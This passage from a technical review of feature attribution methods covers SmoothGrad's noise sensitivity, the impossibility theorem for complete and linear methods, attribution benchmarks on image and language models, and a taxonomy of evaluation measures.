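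Gradient-based methods have a comparable setting, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, σ. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) traces inconsistencies in these methods to a bias towards features that vary rapidly, which each method reduces in its own way. Suppose a model's output includes a ripple, 0.01 × sin(100x). It never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −1 and 1. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy inputs, which multiplies the ripple's slope by exp(−(100σ)²/2). With σ = 0.01, about 61% of the slope remains, and with σ = 0.1 practically none does. Two analysts who use SmoothGrad with different noise levels can therefore get very different scores. The paper suggests finding the best noise level or combining explanations from several.

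Stability also varies within the class. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) ranked three medical image networks by how stable their explanations were, and got different rankings from two gradient-based methods. A hospital would have to choose an explanation method before it could choose the network with the most stable explanations.

The model can also affect how far methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so developers can adjust it. This could reduce confusion for users, but agreement is then weak evidence of accuracy, since two methods can agree and both be misleading.

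*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement without reference to mechanism. Once the analyst has fixed which behaviour to explain and whether to score single features or groups, two explanations disagree only if they differ in how they fill in missing features or how they share out interactions. For example, if a model contains the term 2 × x4 and x4 is correlated with x3, the marginal version of the effect is 2 × x4, while the conditional version adds a contribution from x3. The definition doesn't cover sampling error, but it identifies the causes of disagreement more precisely than class labels do.

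### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a result that applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP. A method that is complete and linear (the attributions for a sum of models are the sum of each model's attributions) can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The main condition is that the set of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. The result applies to tasks such as describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding out whether it relies on irrelevant features, and telling applicants what to change.

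For example, Alex's on-time payment rate of 60% scores −12 against the average applicant's 90%. We could add a function to the network that depends only on the payment rate, is 0 for rates between 50% and 70%, and reaches −24 at 90%.

1. Nothing changes for Alex or for applicants with a similar payment rate. Alex still scores 31, and the slope is still 0.4.
2. By completeness, the added function has attributions that sum to 0 − (−24) = 24. Integrated gradients and SHAP give all of this to the payment rate, the only feature on which the function depends.
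3. By linearity, the payment rate's new score is −12 + 24 = 12.

The same behaviour near Alex's record can thus occur with a score of −12 or 12, and adding a different function could produce any other score. Alex therefore can't tell from the score alone what a slightly better payment rate would do.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or occlusion, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is simple enough. In a linear model, for example, dividing the payment rate's score by the rate's distance from the baseline gives −12/−30 = 0.4, the correct slope. The scores can still be correct as apportionments, since −12 and 12 both accurately describe comparisons with the average applicant. The theorem concerns what is possible within a set of models, and a bank's trained network may not contain anything like the added function.

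Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly. This works well if Alex wants to know about a better payment rate, because the bank can rerun the network at 61%, 65% and 70%.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity together don't support conclusions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey read it more broadly, as showing that no method can have all of a small set of desirable properties, so that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. This reading supports the defence that no attribution method can serve every purpose, which is a reasonable answer to disagreement between methods. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* instead proposes repairing SHAP with new value functions that respect properties described there as fundamental. This can remove known faults, but the theorem still applies if the new scores are both complete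 and linear.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the criticism to the plain gradient and to other explanation types. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction had left open. Their results depend on what the user already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user also knows that |
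|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | its slopes and curvature are small |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | its output can't change faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | any decision tree | the tree is shallow |
| Anchors | any decision tree | the tree is shallow |

For example, the slope of 0.4 at Alex's payment rate of 60% doesn't rule out any score at 65%, because the network could bend sharply in between. But if the slope can't change by more than 0.01 per percentage point, the score at 65% must be between 32.875 and 33.125.

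Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from using local explanations on arbitrarily complex models, not from bad algorithms. They think this problem matters less for debugging than for legal or safety-critical decisions. They also cite studies showing that people can build models that make explanation methods of either class give misleading results.

### A benchmark on images

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a game between two players, which puts gradients and LRP's αβ-rule in one framework. Play starts at the output and moves towards the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides to stop or continue to a lower unit, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each route counts in proportion to the product of its weights. An input's score is the total for routes that reach it on one player's turn minus the total for routes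 that reach it on the other player's turn.

When both sides play optimally, this score is the gradient. In the small function at (0.2, 0.2), the route to x1 crosses two weights of −1, so the turn passes twice and x1 gets a slope of 1. At (1, 1), the ReLU is inactive, so the player stops and both inputs get a slope of 0. In a second game, players spread their moves over the lower units according to how much each unit contributes, which gives the αβ-rule. A temperature setting controls how widely they spread their moves, and values other than 1 yield new propagation rules.

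The paper tested these rules against existing methods on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, using 565 photographs with outlines of the objects. It tuned each method's settings on 50 other photographs so that the heatmaps would locate the object well. The columns below show the share of relevance on the object (higher is better), how much of the category score remains as the highest-scoring 20% of the image is removed (lower is better), and the largest change in the heatmap under small changes to the photograph (lower is better).

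| Method | Mechanism | On the object | Pixel flipping | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | gradient | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP (γ-rule) | propagation rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | propagation rule | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| αβ-rule | propagation rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game with tuned settings | propagation rule | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
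| KernelSHAP | perturbation | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 |

LRP's γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP did better than the gradient-based methods and KernelSHAP on all three measures. This is some evidence that the class matters, but the methods differ in target quantity as well as mechanism. Both gradient-based methods in the table measure sensitivity, while the propagation rules and KernelSHAP apportion the output. The paper's main comparison leaves out integrated gradients, a gradient-based method that also apportions the output.

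The propagation rules also differ widely from one another. The αβ-rule put less relevance on the object than SmoothGrad or KernelSHAP did, while the tuned game put the most there. In another comparison, lowering only the game's temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.461 to 0.723, a bigger difference than the one between the plain gradient and AttnLRP. With the tuned settings, however, the game did worse than the αβ-rule on pixel flipping and stability.

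Even stability isn't always desirable. The αβ-rule was the most stable method in the table, but its heatmaps also kept more of their original structure than any other method's when the researchers randomized the network's weights.

KernelSHAP did best on another measure, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. It succeeded on 96.1% of photographs, compared with 87.3% for the γ-rule. However, KernelSHAP scored 80 segments per photograph and gave every pixel in a segment the same score, so it succeeded if any pixel in the top segment lay on the object. When the researchers drew a single pixel from that segment at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead. The size of the scored units accounts for part of what looks like an effect of mechanism, as it did with the photographs that Krishna and colleagues used.

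The paper also tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and LRP rules again did best on pixel flipping. The best rule on VGG-16 was the epsilon rule, which gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network if ε is negligible. So either gradient times input, a gradient-based method, would do equally well, or the epsilon rule's advantage depends on the size of ε.

### Benchmarks on language models

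*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 language model errors on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, programming, mathematics and agentic tasks. It tested each attribution by altering the highest-scoring tokens and checking whether this corrected the error. AttnLRP and CP-LRP passed this test for all 60 errors, with an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens altered respectively, while the plain gradient failed for some.

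AttnLRP and CP-LRP treat the attention weights differently, but choosing between these two propagation rules mattered less than choosing between either of them and the gradient. This is some evidence for the class labels, although here too the gradient measures sensitivity while the LRP methods divide up the output.

That comparison has no perturbation-based method. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. It compares them with gradient times input and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate SHAP scores. It applies four measures of faithfulness to six models, but it uses only seven prompts, which is too few to rank the classes. One of the measures deletes tokens in order of their scores, which may favour occlusion much as the deletion test on photographs favoured RISE.

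Methods also differ in how they spread their scores. When Huang and Chan kept the same expected share of tokens for every method, some attributions concentrated on a few tokens that were enough to preserve the prediction, some covered broader evidence, and others gave substantial scores to so many tokens that they hardly selected anything. An analyst can see these patterns in the scores without knowing how a method computed them.

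### How researchers sort evaluation measures

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. They merged the measures into 41 groups and sorted them along three dimensions:

- The quality that a measure tests, such as whether an explanation is concise, faithful to the model or stable under small changes to the input.
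- The explanation type to which the measure applies: feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), surrogate models or texts.
- How far the measure intervenes, from inspecting only the explanation to changing the input, retraining the model or requiring a specially built test.

Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to feature attributions, and three of these apply to nothing else. No dimension classifies the explanations by mechanism, although the third comes close to doing so for the measures.

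For most purposes, it is sensible to grade an explanation without considering how it was produced. If SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the same six scores for Alex, both sets of scores should get the same grade. Conciseness can be measured without knowing whether the explanation came from a backward pass.

The arrangement is less helpful when a measure and a method share a mechanism. One of the largest groups, with 75 references, contains measures that change the input in the order an explanation gives and record the effect on the output. Perturbation-based methods compute their scores in a similar way. The framework shows that these measures intervene on the input, but it has no matching entry for the methods, so readers can't use it to find combinations that give a method an advantage.

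Grades for finished explanations also don't show why a method did badly. A poor grade for KernelSHAP could mean that Shapley values were the wrong quantity for the task, that the baseline was unsuitable, or that the analyst ran the model too few times. Only the last problem comes from the mechanism. Dembinsky and colleagues list measures of consistency across repeated runs, which can reveal sampling noise but not systematic error. For example, integrated gradients with five steps returns the same inaccurate attributions every time.

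A fair test of mechanism would compare methods that estimate the same quantity, such as SmoothGrad and C-LIME, and give them the same computing time. Agarwal and colleagues came close, but only on small networks with few features, where the difference in the number of samples matters least.
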